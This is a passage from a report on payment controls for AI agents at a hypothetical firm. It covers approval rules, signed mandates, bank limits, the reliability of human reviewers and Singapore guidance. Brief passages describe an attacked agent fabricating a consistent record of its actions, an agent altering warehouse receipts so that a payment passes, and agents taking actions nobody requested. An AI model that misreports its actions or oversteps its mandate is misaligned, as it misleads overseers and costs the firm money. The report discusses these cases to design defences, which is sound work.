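One of SAFR's case studies covers payments and treasury operations (managing a firm's own cash), where agents execute routine transactions within predefined mandates. Rajah & Tann Asia says this improves efficiency and reduces operational friction, but it gives no error or loss figures, so its account is not evidence of how many bad payments the checks stop. According to Fintech News Singapore, the paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife across all its use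 cases.

A treasury mandate at Larkmoor might let the agent move money between two of the US entity's accounts at the same bank, as long as the payroll account keeps at least $500,000. The engine could auto-execute a $200,000 transfer, even though that is well above the value limit for suppliers, because a second transfer would reverse any mistake. It would escalate a transfer that left $450,000 in the payroll account, and deny one to an account outside the approved list.

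A firm can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces the record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests. The gateway seems safer for payments because it still works if the agent fails to produce a record. The record may also be false. Boksic reports that SAFR acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could lead an agent to fabricate a consistent account of its actions. He recommends comparing the agent's record with an independent record of its requests. His company sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound. Larkmoor's program should look up the purchase order itself instead of accepting the agent's claim to have checked it.

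### Larkmoor's rules in order

The following rules for supplier payments combine the limits from earlier sections. The country grades and amounts come from the approval table for cross-border and domestic payments.

```
CHECK(payment)
  1. If the agent is not on the register, or has no current mandate
     for this type of payment:
         DENY
  2. If the payee, account, amount, currency or invoice is missing,
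     or a list or record that the rules need is unavailable:
         ESCALATE to the accounts team for the data, then start again
  3. If the payee is a confirmed sanctions match, or the ledger
     shows the invoice as paid:
         DENY and alert the responsible person
  4. Add up every approval that applies:
         possible sanctions match, or owners unknown
             -> compliance officer first, then one reviewer
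                (two in grade C)
         new payee or new bank details
             -> phone check and one reviewer
                (plus the compliance officer in grade C)
         invoice total above the agent's limit -> one reviewer
         invoice total above the second limit  -> two reviewers
         any running total above its cap       -> one reviewer
     If a country on the route is unknown, use grade C.
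  5. If the payment needs any approval:
         lock the invoice, ESCALATE and go to AWAIT
  6. Otherwise:
         reserve the amount in the running totals
         OBSERVE if the payment is unusual, or else AUTO-EXECUTE

AWAIT(payment, approvals)
     If anyone refuses:
         DENY
     If an approver does not answer within one working day:
         ask that person's deputy
     If an approval is still missing at the end of the payment date:
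         DENY and alert the finance manager
     If everyone approves:
         run CHECK again with current lists and records
         if a detail has changed, or CHECK denies the payment or
         requires another approval: cancel the approvals, start again
         otherwise: mark the approvals as used and send the payment
```

The rules that refuse a payment run before those that send it to a reviewer, so that a hurried reviewer cannot approve a payment to a sanctioned company. The test for missing data comes before the sanctions rule because screening a blank name would find no match.

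The program adds up the approvals in step 4 instead of stopping at the first rule that applies. Otherwise a $60,000 domestic payment to a new supplier might match the rule for new payees and go to one reviewer, although its amount requires two.

An unanswered request never counts as approval, just as the British Treasury's departments may not treat silence as consent. Boksic quotes SAFR's description of escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record. A strict deadline will make some payments late, but a day's interest on $40,000 at 5% a year is only about $5.50. After a refusal or a missed deadline, the invoice should stay locked until a person reopens it, so the agent does not keep resubmitting the payment.

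A fixed program will consistently apply a wrong rule if somebody misconfigures it, as happened in the earlier $40,000 overpayment. Larkmoor should require two people to approve any change to the rules, and should send the program a dummy payment of $12,501 every day to confirm that it escalates the payment.

The program also needs a way to stop payments in an emergency. Davidovic and Tourpe favour graduated responses over an abrupt shutdown, and warn that a badly designed kill switch could become a single point of failure or let an attacker halt legitimate payments. Larkmoor could first hold payments to one supplier, then all unattended payments, then all payments. Any reviewer should be able to stop payments, but only the finance director should be able to restart them.

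### Three payments through the check

Suppose the US entity owes $900 to a domestic supplier it has paid for years, $40,000 to the same supplier on another invoice, and $900 to a new laboratory in Chile. Larkmoor has made only 12 payments from the US to Chile, so that country pair is in grade C.

| Step | $900, known supplier | $40,000, same supplier | $900, new payee in Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
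| Agent and mandate | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Required data | Complete | Complete | Currency missing |
| Sanctions and duplicates | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Approvals needed | None | Two reviewers | One reviewer and the compliance officer, after a phone check |
| Outcome | Auto-execute | Escalate | Escalate for the currency, then for approval |

The program releases the first payment within seconds and adds $900 to the supplier's running totals. Nobody at Larkmoor sees it unless it is in the monthly sample.

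For the $40,000 payment, the program locks the invoice before it contacts the reviewers. If the agent tries to make four $10,000 payments while it waits for approval, the program rejects them all. Both reviewers approve the payment on Tuesday, and it is due to go out on Friday. If the supplier's bank details change on Wednesday, the second run of CHECK finds the difference, and the payment needs a phone check and new approvals.

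The laboratory's invoice is for "$900", and the purchase order doesn't specify a currency. Chile also writes its peso with a dollar sign, and 900 pesos are worth about one US dollar. The program sends the question to the accounts team, which confirms with the laboratory that it means US dollars. A reviewer then phones the number in the contract to verify the account, and the compliance officer checks the owners. None of these steps depends on the size of the payment. The laboratory's next $900 invoice will need only one reviewer, as long as its bank details and screening result stay the same.

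### Binding an approval to one payment

If two reviewers approve only "the payment to the supplier", the agent could still change the amount or the account before sending it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Similarly, the dynamic linking rule in European payment law ties a customer's authentication to a specific amount and recipient.

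The program can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the payment's details. It writes the paying entity, payee, account, amount, currency, invoice, route and payment date in a fixed order, calculates the code, and has each reviewer sign it. Just before release, it calculates the code again. If the agent has changed even one digit of the account number, the codes will not match and the program will not send the payment. For a currency conversion, the signed details should also include the most Larkmoor will pay.

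Matching details alone are not enough. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an unadopted individual proposal to the internet's main standards body, lists failures in which each earlier control appears to work. One agent may use an approval meant for another, or a payment may go to an account after its approval has been withdrawn. The credentials are valid and the bank message is correctly formed, but neither establishes whether this exact instruction may settle now.

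The approval should name the agent and work only once. The program has to mark it as used in the same uninterrupted step that releases the payment. Otherwise, if two identical requests for $40,000 arrived together, the same pair of signatures could authorize both.

An approval must also expire, because the facts behind it can change. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* says governance must account for a person's ability to revoke or redirect an action at the moment of execution. At Larkmoor, an approval lapses at the end of the payment date, or earlier if the reviewer withdraws it or loses the authority to give it. A one-hour expiry would be stricter, but the agent submits large payments up to a week early, so reviewers would have to approve nearly all of them twice.

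### Signed mandates

Larkmoor's program can verify its own mandates, but outside sellers and banks have no access to its records. A signed mandate lets them confirm an agent's authority without them. The person who grants the authority signs the mandate with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in 2025, uses three mandates. According to Coinlive's *What have the payment giants done in the past month*, the Intent Mandate sets the conditions for a purchase, the Cart Mandate authorises a specific basket of goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the card network and issuer that an AI agent is involved.

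Suppose a laboratory manager signs an Intent Mandate for up to 20 boxes of pipette tips at no more than $45 a box, valid until the end of the month. The agent finds them at $44. If the manager then signs a Cart Mandate for 20 boxes from that seller, at a total of $880, that signature is a sign-off. If the manager is absent, the agent can complete the purchase under the Intent Mandate alone, and the payment is unattended. The value limit would determine which purchases need a signed Cart Mandate.

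A mandate should also restrict what kind of transaction the agent can make. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars that makes an unauthorised leveraged bet instead. A value limit of $12,500 would not stop the bet, but a mandate that permits only currency conversion would, if the program enforces it.

A signature cannot show how much of a budget remains. If two copies of Larkmoor's agent each present the same $900 mandate for an $880 order, both signatures are genuine, but the orders total $1,760. The program must still check its shared record of totals and confirm that nobody has revoked the mandate.

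The legal position is also unsettled. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. Davidovic and Tourpe add that under most payment regimes each order should be traceable to an authorised instruction, which a broad mandate may not provide. A signed mandate would be useful evidence in a dispute but might not settle it.

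Several schemes are competing to set the format for mandates. Forkast lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Ant International's AMP, and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), from GLEIF, the foundation behind the global system of company identifiers, proposes credentials that also link an agent to the legal entity it represents. This could help a supplier in Thailand tell whether an order comes from Larkmoor's Singapore entity or an impostor. Until one format becomes standard, Larkmoor should keep the master copy of each mandate in its own system and convert it to whatever format the other side accepts.

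### Limits at the bank or card network

Larkmoor's own program can fail, so the bank should enforce a limit too. The firm can ask the bank for two sets of credentials, one that allows payments of up to $12,500 without human approval and another that requires two people to approve each payment in the bank's portal. If somebody misconfigures the program again, the bank will refuse an unattended payment of $40,000. A written agreement with the bank would also strengthen Larkmoor's legal claim if the bank processed the payment anyway.

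The bank's limit is a cruder control. An attacker who took over the program could still send payments of $12,000 until the total reached the bank's daily limit. The bank also cannot see the purchase order or the warehouse receipt, so it cannot tell whether Larkmoor owes the money.

For small purchases, the damage can be limited further with a virtual card, a card number that has its own spending limit and that the issuer can restrict to one seller. If Larkmoor's agent manages a $900 monthly subscription, a card restricted to that seller and amount caps the loss at $900 a month, even if an outsider takes full control of the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* describes the broader approach, in which the firm keeps its cash in central accounts and gives software only the authority to spend it.

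Some payment companies also issue tokens that let an agent use a customer's approved payment method without access to the card or account details. For firms that pay in stablecoins (digital assets designed to keep a steady value against a currency), programmable wallets can enforce spending limits and restrict payments to approved payees, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. Each of these controls works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

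### Payments that rest on false records

A correct policy check can still release a payment that Larkmoor does not owe. In the filter housings example, the warehouse logged 46 of the 48 housings. If a worker had logged 48 by mistake, the agent would have proposed paying $6,000. The program would have found a known supplier, a matching order and an amount below the limit, and sent $250 too much.

The agent can also create the false record itself. Suppose it has permission to correct warehouse receipts, and the supplier emails to say that all 48 housings arrived. The agent changes 46 to 48, matches the invoice and proposes $6,000. Electronic Payments International warns that a sequence of steps can lead to a bad result even when each step is authorised and correct by itself. Larkmoor can prevent this version by having the program read receipts from the warehouse system, where the agent cannot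 change them. The same applies to supplier records, sanctions results and every other input to the rules.

That separation does not help if a person enters false data. An employee who gets a fake supplier through the first approval could bill Larkmoor $900 a month for calibration work that nobody did. Every invoice would pass the check, and the fraud would cost $10,800 in a year. A reviewer who samples 150 of the 9,000 smallest payments each month would have only about an 18% chance of selecting any of the year's 12 fraudulent payments. Even then, the invoice and the order would not reveal that the work never took place. A better test would be to ask the laboratory that supposedly received the service, as long as the employee behind the fraud is not the one who answers.

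## Human sign-off: design and reliability

The policy check can hold a $40,000 payment for human review, but this only helps if the reviewer notices that the invoice is for $4,000. The calculations so far assume a detection rate (d) of 0.6, meaning that reviewers catch 60% of wrong payments. A firm that never measures its own rate may be paying for reviews that catch very few of them.

### Payments that approvers got wrong

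In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them about $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding loan. One person had entered the payment, another had checked it, and a senior manager had given final approval. According to the trial court's 2021 findings, the loan software would send the principal to the lenders unless the user filled in three fields to divert it to an internal account. All three believed that one field was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not state the amount.

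A fourth approver who, like the first three, expected $7.8 million to leave the bank would probably have approved the payment too. A screen showing that $894 million was leaving would have been more useful. Citibank found the error the next day and recovered about $385 million by asking for it back, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. Ten asset managers kept roughly $500 million, and the trial court let them. East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports that an appeals court ruled for Citibank two years after the payment.

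In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), a Financial Times article, describes how it happened. Sanctions screening had blocked four payments, totalling $280, to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. That screen filled the amount field with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the entry and missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

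No money left the bank. Citigroup said that an $81 trillion payment could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped it (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The case still shows that a person whose job is to check an entry can miss an absurd amount. The employee who caught the error was looking at the balances instead of the entry.

A $280 payment is below every value limit, so Larkmoor's program should compare each amount, however small, with the invoice and the order. Staff should also never have to retype a payment after a hold.

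The British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to fraud in January 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The South China Morning Post reports that he then joined a video conference with people he thought were the CFO and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five accounts over a week. Fraudsters had faked the people on the call. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

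Calling the CFO on a number from the staff directory would probably have helped the Arup employee. Looking more closely at the payment screen would not have, because the details matched what he believed he had been told to do. A second approver who had not been on the video call might also have refused the payment, but the reports describe only one deceived employee, so the case does not show whether dual approval would have worked.

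None of these firms was using a payment agent, and none of the cases gives a value for d. Errors that a checker catches generally don't make the news. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin describe, but banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody outside the banks can compare the number of failures with the number of checks.

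### Rare errors and trusted machines

Experiments can measure how often people catch errors because the researchers know where the errors are. Several have studied automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. All the students had the same instruments, and some also had a computer aid that reported most but not all events. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed 3% of the same events.

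Larkmoor's reviewers are in much the same position as the students with the aid. The agent has already matched the invoice and found nothing wrong, and it is usually right.

People also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool stopped looking sooner.

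Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

At Larkmoor, wrong payments are rarer still. With 200 reviews a month and an error rate of 0.2%, a wrong payment reaches a reviewer about every two and a half months. If reviewers catch 60% of them, they find one about every four months. If two reviewers split the work equally, each finds one about every eight months. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time, so Larkmoor can't judge reviewers by how often their decisions are correct.

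The miss rates from these experiments do not apply directly to payment review, because comparing an invoice with an order is more structured than searching an image. A reviewer can follow a list of checks and finish it even when nothing looks wrong. But someone who has completed the list 500 times without finding anything will be tempted to skip parts of it.

### Studies of people approving agents' actions

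In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. About a third of them let the assistant buy $12 of travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

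The 59.6% matches Larkmoor's assumed detection rate only by coincidence. The participants had no real money at stake, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful. For example, 88% of this group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the extra actions. But nearly two in five proposals went too far, so participants had far more reason to be alert than someone who sees one wrong payment in 500.

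Another group first wrote rules for different kinds of action, and mostly chose to be asked each time. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and they saw only the actions that their own rules required them to approve. Still, the rule-writers received 40% fewer prompts and do not seem to have examined them more carefully.

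The approval screen also makes a difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains invoice rows that the user said not to share.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions refused | Legitimate actions refused | Median time |
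|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the result | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. After adjustment, the two fullest screens differed by 7.9 percentage points in unsafe approvals, which could be chance (the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two screens each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

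If Larkmoor's detection rate on its 200 large payments rose from 45% to 76%, it would prevent about $5,900 more in expected losses each month. The extra reading would take less than an hour in total. Reviewers would also refuse about 12 more correct payments, which staff would have to sort out. The real gain would probably be smaller, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were not finance staff and, on average, half the proposals they saw contained unsafe actions.

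A better approval screen doesn't help if the user has stopped reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts showed commands but not their effects. Reports of problems can't show how common either problem is, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, also found that how closely people monitor agents depends on trust, time and fatigue.

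### Workload and haste

Six minutes is a reasonable allowance for reading an invoice, an order and a delivery record. At $60 an hour for staff, it accounts for the $6 review cost. Over 21 working days a month, Larkmoor's possible rules would take this much time:

| Payments that need sign-off | Reviews a month | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above $12,500 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Above $12,500, or above $1,250 if they cross a border | 550 | 2.6 |
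| Above $12,500, and every cross-border payment | 2,650 | 12.6 |
| All payments | 10,000 | 47.6 |

Phone calls and second approvals would add to these figures. One person can fit an hour of reviews into an ordinary day, but 12.6 hours would take more than one and a half full-time employees. If Larkmoor adopted the blanket cross-border rule but set aside only an hour a day for reviews, reviewers would have less than 30 seconds for each payment.

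Haste lowers the detection rate because people in a hurry do the quick checks and skip the slow ones. Suppose a full review at Larkmoor consists of four steps:

| Step | Time | Errors caught so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the payee, amount and currency with the invoice | 1 minute | 20% |
| Look for an earlier payment of the same invoice | 1 minute | 35% |
| Check the history of the bank account | 1 minute | 45% |
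| Read the order, the delivery record and the contract terms | 3 minutes | 60% |

A reviewer who stops after three minutes saves Larkmoor $600 a month in staff time on 200 payments. But the detection rate falls to 45%, which raises expected losses by about $2,880. The reviewer also skips the step that would reveal that the warehouse received 46 housings instead of 48.

The approval record doesn't show whether a review took three minutes or six. Larkmoor should therefore log how long each review takes, and could cap each person's workload at perhaps 20 reviews a day. Reviewers could easily get around a minimum review time, enforced by a button that stays grey for two minutes, by doing something else while they wait.

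### What the approver should see

A good approval screen puts the evidence for and against the payment in one place. The program should collect this evidence directly from Larkmoor's records, as it does for its own checks.

| On the screen | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original invoice, open at the total | The agent read $4,000.00 as $40,000 |
| The exact amount, currency and account that the bank will receive | The payment differs from what the reviewer expects, as at Citibank |
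| The purchase order and delivery record | Some of the goods never arrived |
| The history of the payee's bank details, including who changed them and when | Someone replaced the account number last week |
| Recent payments to the same supplier | Larkmoor has already paid this invoice, or the amount is unusual |
| The reason for the hold | Which rule stopped the payment and what needs particular attention |
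| Any missing evidence, clearly marked | The program couldn't find a delivery record |

The reason for the hold should be specific, such as "ten times this supplier's usual invoice" rather than "exceeds limit", so that the reviewer knows what to look for. But a specific reason can also narrow the reviewer's attention too much. Someone told to check a new bank account may check it thoroughly and overlook the amount, so the screen should still require every step of the review.

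For large payments, Larkmoor could hide the agent's amount until the reviewer has typed in the amount due on the invoice. This takes a few seconds and makes it hard to approve $40,000 while glancing at an invoice for $4,000. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) offers some experimental support for the idea. It found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers will probably complain.

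A one-line summary, such as "this payment settles order 4471 in full", saves time but is one more thing the reviewer has to trust. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. They also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display that helped people find agents' errors faster also gave them false confidence. The summary should link to its supporting documents, and the reviewer should open them.

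### Calling back and refusing

Larkmoor already requires a phone call before the first payment to a new account. On that call, the reviewer should ask the supplier to read out the account number, then check it against the one on the screen. If the reviewer instead asks, "Is your account number still the one ending in 4417?", a supplier who is busy or wants to be helpful may just say yes.

The same check should apply to unusual instructions from inside the firm. If the finance director asks for an urgent $200,000 payment to an unfamiliar company, someone who was not part of that conversation should call the director on the number in the staff directory. If the request is fraudulent, joining another video call through a link in the original message would connect the caller to the same fraudsters.

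A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. The Arup employee had doubts, but he thought the instruction came from the chief financial officer. Larkmoor should let any reviewer refuse a payment, however senior the person who wants it, and should not let that person overrule the refusal. Another authorised reviewer could approve the payment after recording what resolved the doubt.

Reviewers have to be able to refuse a payment without much effort or penalty. If they must write a page of explanation for each refusal but can approve with one click, they will approve more than they should. The same will happen if the firm ranks them by how many payments they clear. Picking a reason from a short list, which includes "something looks wrong", is enough to start an inquiry.

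### When a second approver helps

Two approvers who each catch 60% of errors, independently of each other, catch 84% between them, because both miss the same error only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). In practice, approvers often influence each other.

| How the payment is approved | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| One approver | 60% |
| Two independent approvers | 84% |
| The second mostly trusts the first, and catches 20% of what the first missed | 68% |
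| Each relies on the other, and catches only 40% | 64% |

In the last row, Larkmoor pays for twice as many reviews and catches barely more errors. If each approver caught less than about 37% of errors, two would catch fewer than one careful person. Extra approvers might catch no errors like Citibank's, where everyone has the same mistaken belief about the software.

*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested this in simulated flights. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer had not reported, and to follow its incorrect advice. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed incorrect advice, but not how often they missed events. This is discouraging for Larkmoor, because a reviewer who fails to notice a duplicate invoice is making the kind of error that training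 did not reduce.

If the second approver relies on the first, the payment size at which a second approver is worth paying for also rises. The $37,500 threshold for domestic payments is based on the assumption that the second approver catches half of the errors the first missed. If the second approver caught only 20% of them, the threshold would be about $94,000.

Larkmoor can make the two reviews more independent. The second approver should not see the first one's decision, and neither should report to the other. They could also start from different evidence, with one working out what Larkmoor owes from the order and delivery record, and the other checking the bank details and calling the supplier if those details are new. Both should still read the original invoice, because if they shared no evidence, only one of them could catch any given error.

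### Measuring the detection rate

Larkmoor can measure d much faster by planting known errors in the queue than by waiting for real ones. At 0.4 wrong payments a month, collecting 30 would take more than six years, and the firm would have to find the ones its reviewers missed.

1. Someone outside the review team makes a realistic payment proposal with one error in it, preferably based on a mistake the agent has made before.
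2. The program marks it as a test so that it cannot go to the bank even if everyone approves it. It hides the mark from the reviewers and the agent.
3. The reviewer handles it like any other payment.
4. The program reveals the test straight after the decision, before the reviewer calls a supplier about an error that does not exist, and records the result and the time taken.

Ten tests a month would take about an hour of reviewing and cost $60, plus the time to prepare them. Suppose reviewers catch 36 of the first 60:

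| Planted error | Tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bank account | 15 | 6 |
| Duplicate payment | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong amount | 15 | 11 |
| Payment not yet due under the contract | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 36 |

The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 71%, which would put the break-even amount between roughly $10,500 and $15,800. The breakdown by error type is probably more useful than the total. Reviewers caught only 40% of the wrong bank accounts, the errors that cost Larkmoor most, so the company should improve the bank-detail history on the screen before it works on duplicates. With only 15 tests of each type, though, these figures can only suggest where to look.

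The tests also raise the detection rate they measure. With ten planted errors among 210 proposals, about one proposal in 20 contains an error instead of one in 500, and people find errors more easily when errors are more common. This benefits Larkmoor, but the measured rate applies only while the tests continue. If the firm measured d for six months and then stopped testing, the true rate would probably fall.

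Planted errors must be hard to tell from real ones. If they all involve unfamiliar suppliers, reviewers will learn to look for strange names. Tests should also run late on Fridays and at month-end, when reviewers are most likely to rush.

Staff should know that the tests exist and that a missed one leads to a better screen or more time, not a reprimand. Otherwise the safest course for a reviewer is to refuse anything slightly unusual. Someone who refused every payment would have a perfect detection rate, so Larkmoor should also count the correct payments that reviewers refuse.

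### The cost of waiting

For most invoices, a day's delay costs a few dollars in interest. The liquidity risk that Davidovic and Tourpe warn of can be more serious, because the firm may not have enough cash when a payment is due.

Larkmoor's large payments average about $1.14 million a working day. Suppose another agent manages the firm's cash, keeping $1.5 million in the payment account and moving anything above that into a deposit that takes a week to withdraw. On Monday the only approver is ill, so no large payments go out, and the agent moves the unspent money into the deposit. On Tuesday the approver returns and releases two days of payments, about $2.3 million, which leaves the account almost $800,000 short.

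A late approval in one entity can also delay payments by others in the group. If the German entity needs a transfer from the US entity before it can pay its suppliers, one missing signature in the US delays all of those payments.

If the bank accepts same-day payments until 16:00, Larkmoor could set a 14:00 cut-off for approvals. That leaves time to ask a deputy or, if nobody can approve, to tell the finance manager. The program should keep the cash for held payments in the account so that the agent managing it doesn't treat the money as spare. People may rush approvals just before the cut-off, so that is another good time for a planted error.

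**Deputies.** Larkmoor's rules bring in a deputy after one working day, which is too late for a payment due the same afternoon. For such payments, the program should send the deputy the approval request at noon. Deputies who review payments only during the holidays will have little practice, so they should take a regular share of the queue and the tests.

**Safe defaults.** Larkmoor refuses any payment that nobody has approved by the end of its payment date. That suits most supplier invoices, but missing payroll or a tax deadline can do real damage. Larkmoor should have someone approve payroll and tax payments several days early, to a fixed list of recipients, and keep a credit line for days when the money is in the wrong account. If it made exceptions for payments close to their deadline, fraudsters would soon time their invoices to qualify.

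Davidovic and Tourpe consider human approval insufficient by itself, particularly when failures cluster or there is little time to respond. At roundtables described by the Bank of England (2026), several participants from regulated firms suggested that risk management should put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. If an agent misreads a supplier's new invoice layout and submits 50 wrong payments in a morning, a reviewer who has seen no errors for months may assume that the new layout explains anything unusual and approve them all. A single refusal should therefore hold the other 49 payments and cut that supplier's limit to $0.

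## What financial supervisors expect

Larkmoor makes laboratory equipment, so no financial supervisor examines how it pays its suppliers. But supervisors do oversee its banks, and may oversee the company that provides its agent. A bank that must explain its controls to a supervisor will probably ask Larkmoor about the agent before issuing it a login. An auditor, an insurer or a court may also use supervisors' guidance to judge whether Larkmoor took reasonable care.

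None of the authorities covered here appears to have set an amount above which a person must approve an AI agent's payment. Most describe the kinds of action that need approval, or call for human oversight in general, and let the firm set the amount.

### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA gives the most detailed advice on when a person should approve an agent's action, but it does not supervise banks, and its framework is voluntary. When a member of parliament asked about agentic AI, the digital ministry (MDDI) referred developers to the framework as guidance and said that controls should match a system's risks and autonomy.

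IMDA lists four kinds of action that may need a checkpoint:

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | Larkmoor's rule |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data, or anything that may trigger liability | A person approves new bank details and possible sanctions matches |
| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently, making payments | A person approves payments above the value limit |
| Atypical | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | The program releases the payment with a flag |
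| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | Larkmoor's directors set a $25,000 ceiling |

Larkmoor falls short of IMDA's suggestion to ask a person before taking atypical actions. If a supplier that usually bills $200 sends a $600 invoice, the program releases the payment and flags it for monitoring. With the usual figures for recovery and detection, human sign-off on a $600 payment is worthwhile if more than about 4% of such unusual payments are wrong. Larkmoor can measure that rate by marking unusual invoices during its parallel run.

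IMDA lists payments as irreversible, but it says only that checkpoints "can include" such actions. A firm can therefore treat the list as a set of candidates for checkpoints and still leave small payments to the agent, as the third level of autonomy does. Payments also vary in how far they can be reversed, and a limit based on the unrecovered share, L, already accounts for this.

An examiner could still object that small losses add up, because Larkmoor's agent pays out $9.3 million a month without human approval under a $12,500 per-payment limit. Larkmoor would have to show that its caps on total payments work.

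One of IMDA's case studies uses a limit that changes every month. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that caps the combined bank transfer at total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. If Larkmoor did the same for a $400,000 payroll with a 5% margin, its agent could send up to $420,000 in one transfer, more than 30 times the ordinary value limit. This seems reasonable because a person can predict the total beforehand, but the cap would not catch a salary sent to the wrong employee.

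### Measuring whether approval works

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, since a low rate may mean they approve proposals without reading them. At Larkmoor, however, errors are so rare that even careful reviewers would correctly refuse only about one payment in 830.

The measure becomes more useful when reviewers also see test payments with planted errors. If Larkmoor adds ten of these a month to its 200 large payments, reviewers who catch 60% of errors will correctly refuse about 3% of the payments they see, while those who catch 20% will refuse about 1%.

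IMDA also suggests monitoring response times and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. For high-risk actions, it says a firm can require reviewers to write a justification before they approve or reject. Larkmoor should require one only for approvals, so that rejecting stays easy.

### Singapore's financial regulator

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and payment firms, consulted from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 on guidelines for managing AI risk. The draft sets out what MAS expects of financial institutions and covers AI agents, according to Ang and Samynathan (2026) in *Fintech 2026*. The draft imposes no duties, and even final MAS guidelines lack the force of law, though MAS may consider how well an institution follows them when assessing its risk. A bank should check whether MAS has issued a final version before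 it designs controls around the draft.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR, the framework for checking agents' actions before they take effect, does not set out supervisory expectations or anticipate future ones. SAFR does address when a person should become involved, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*.

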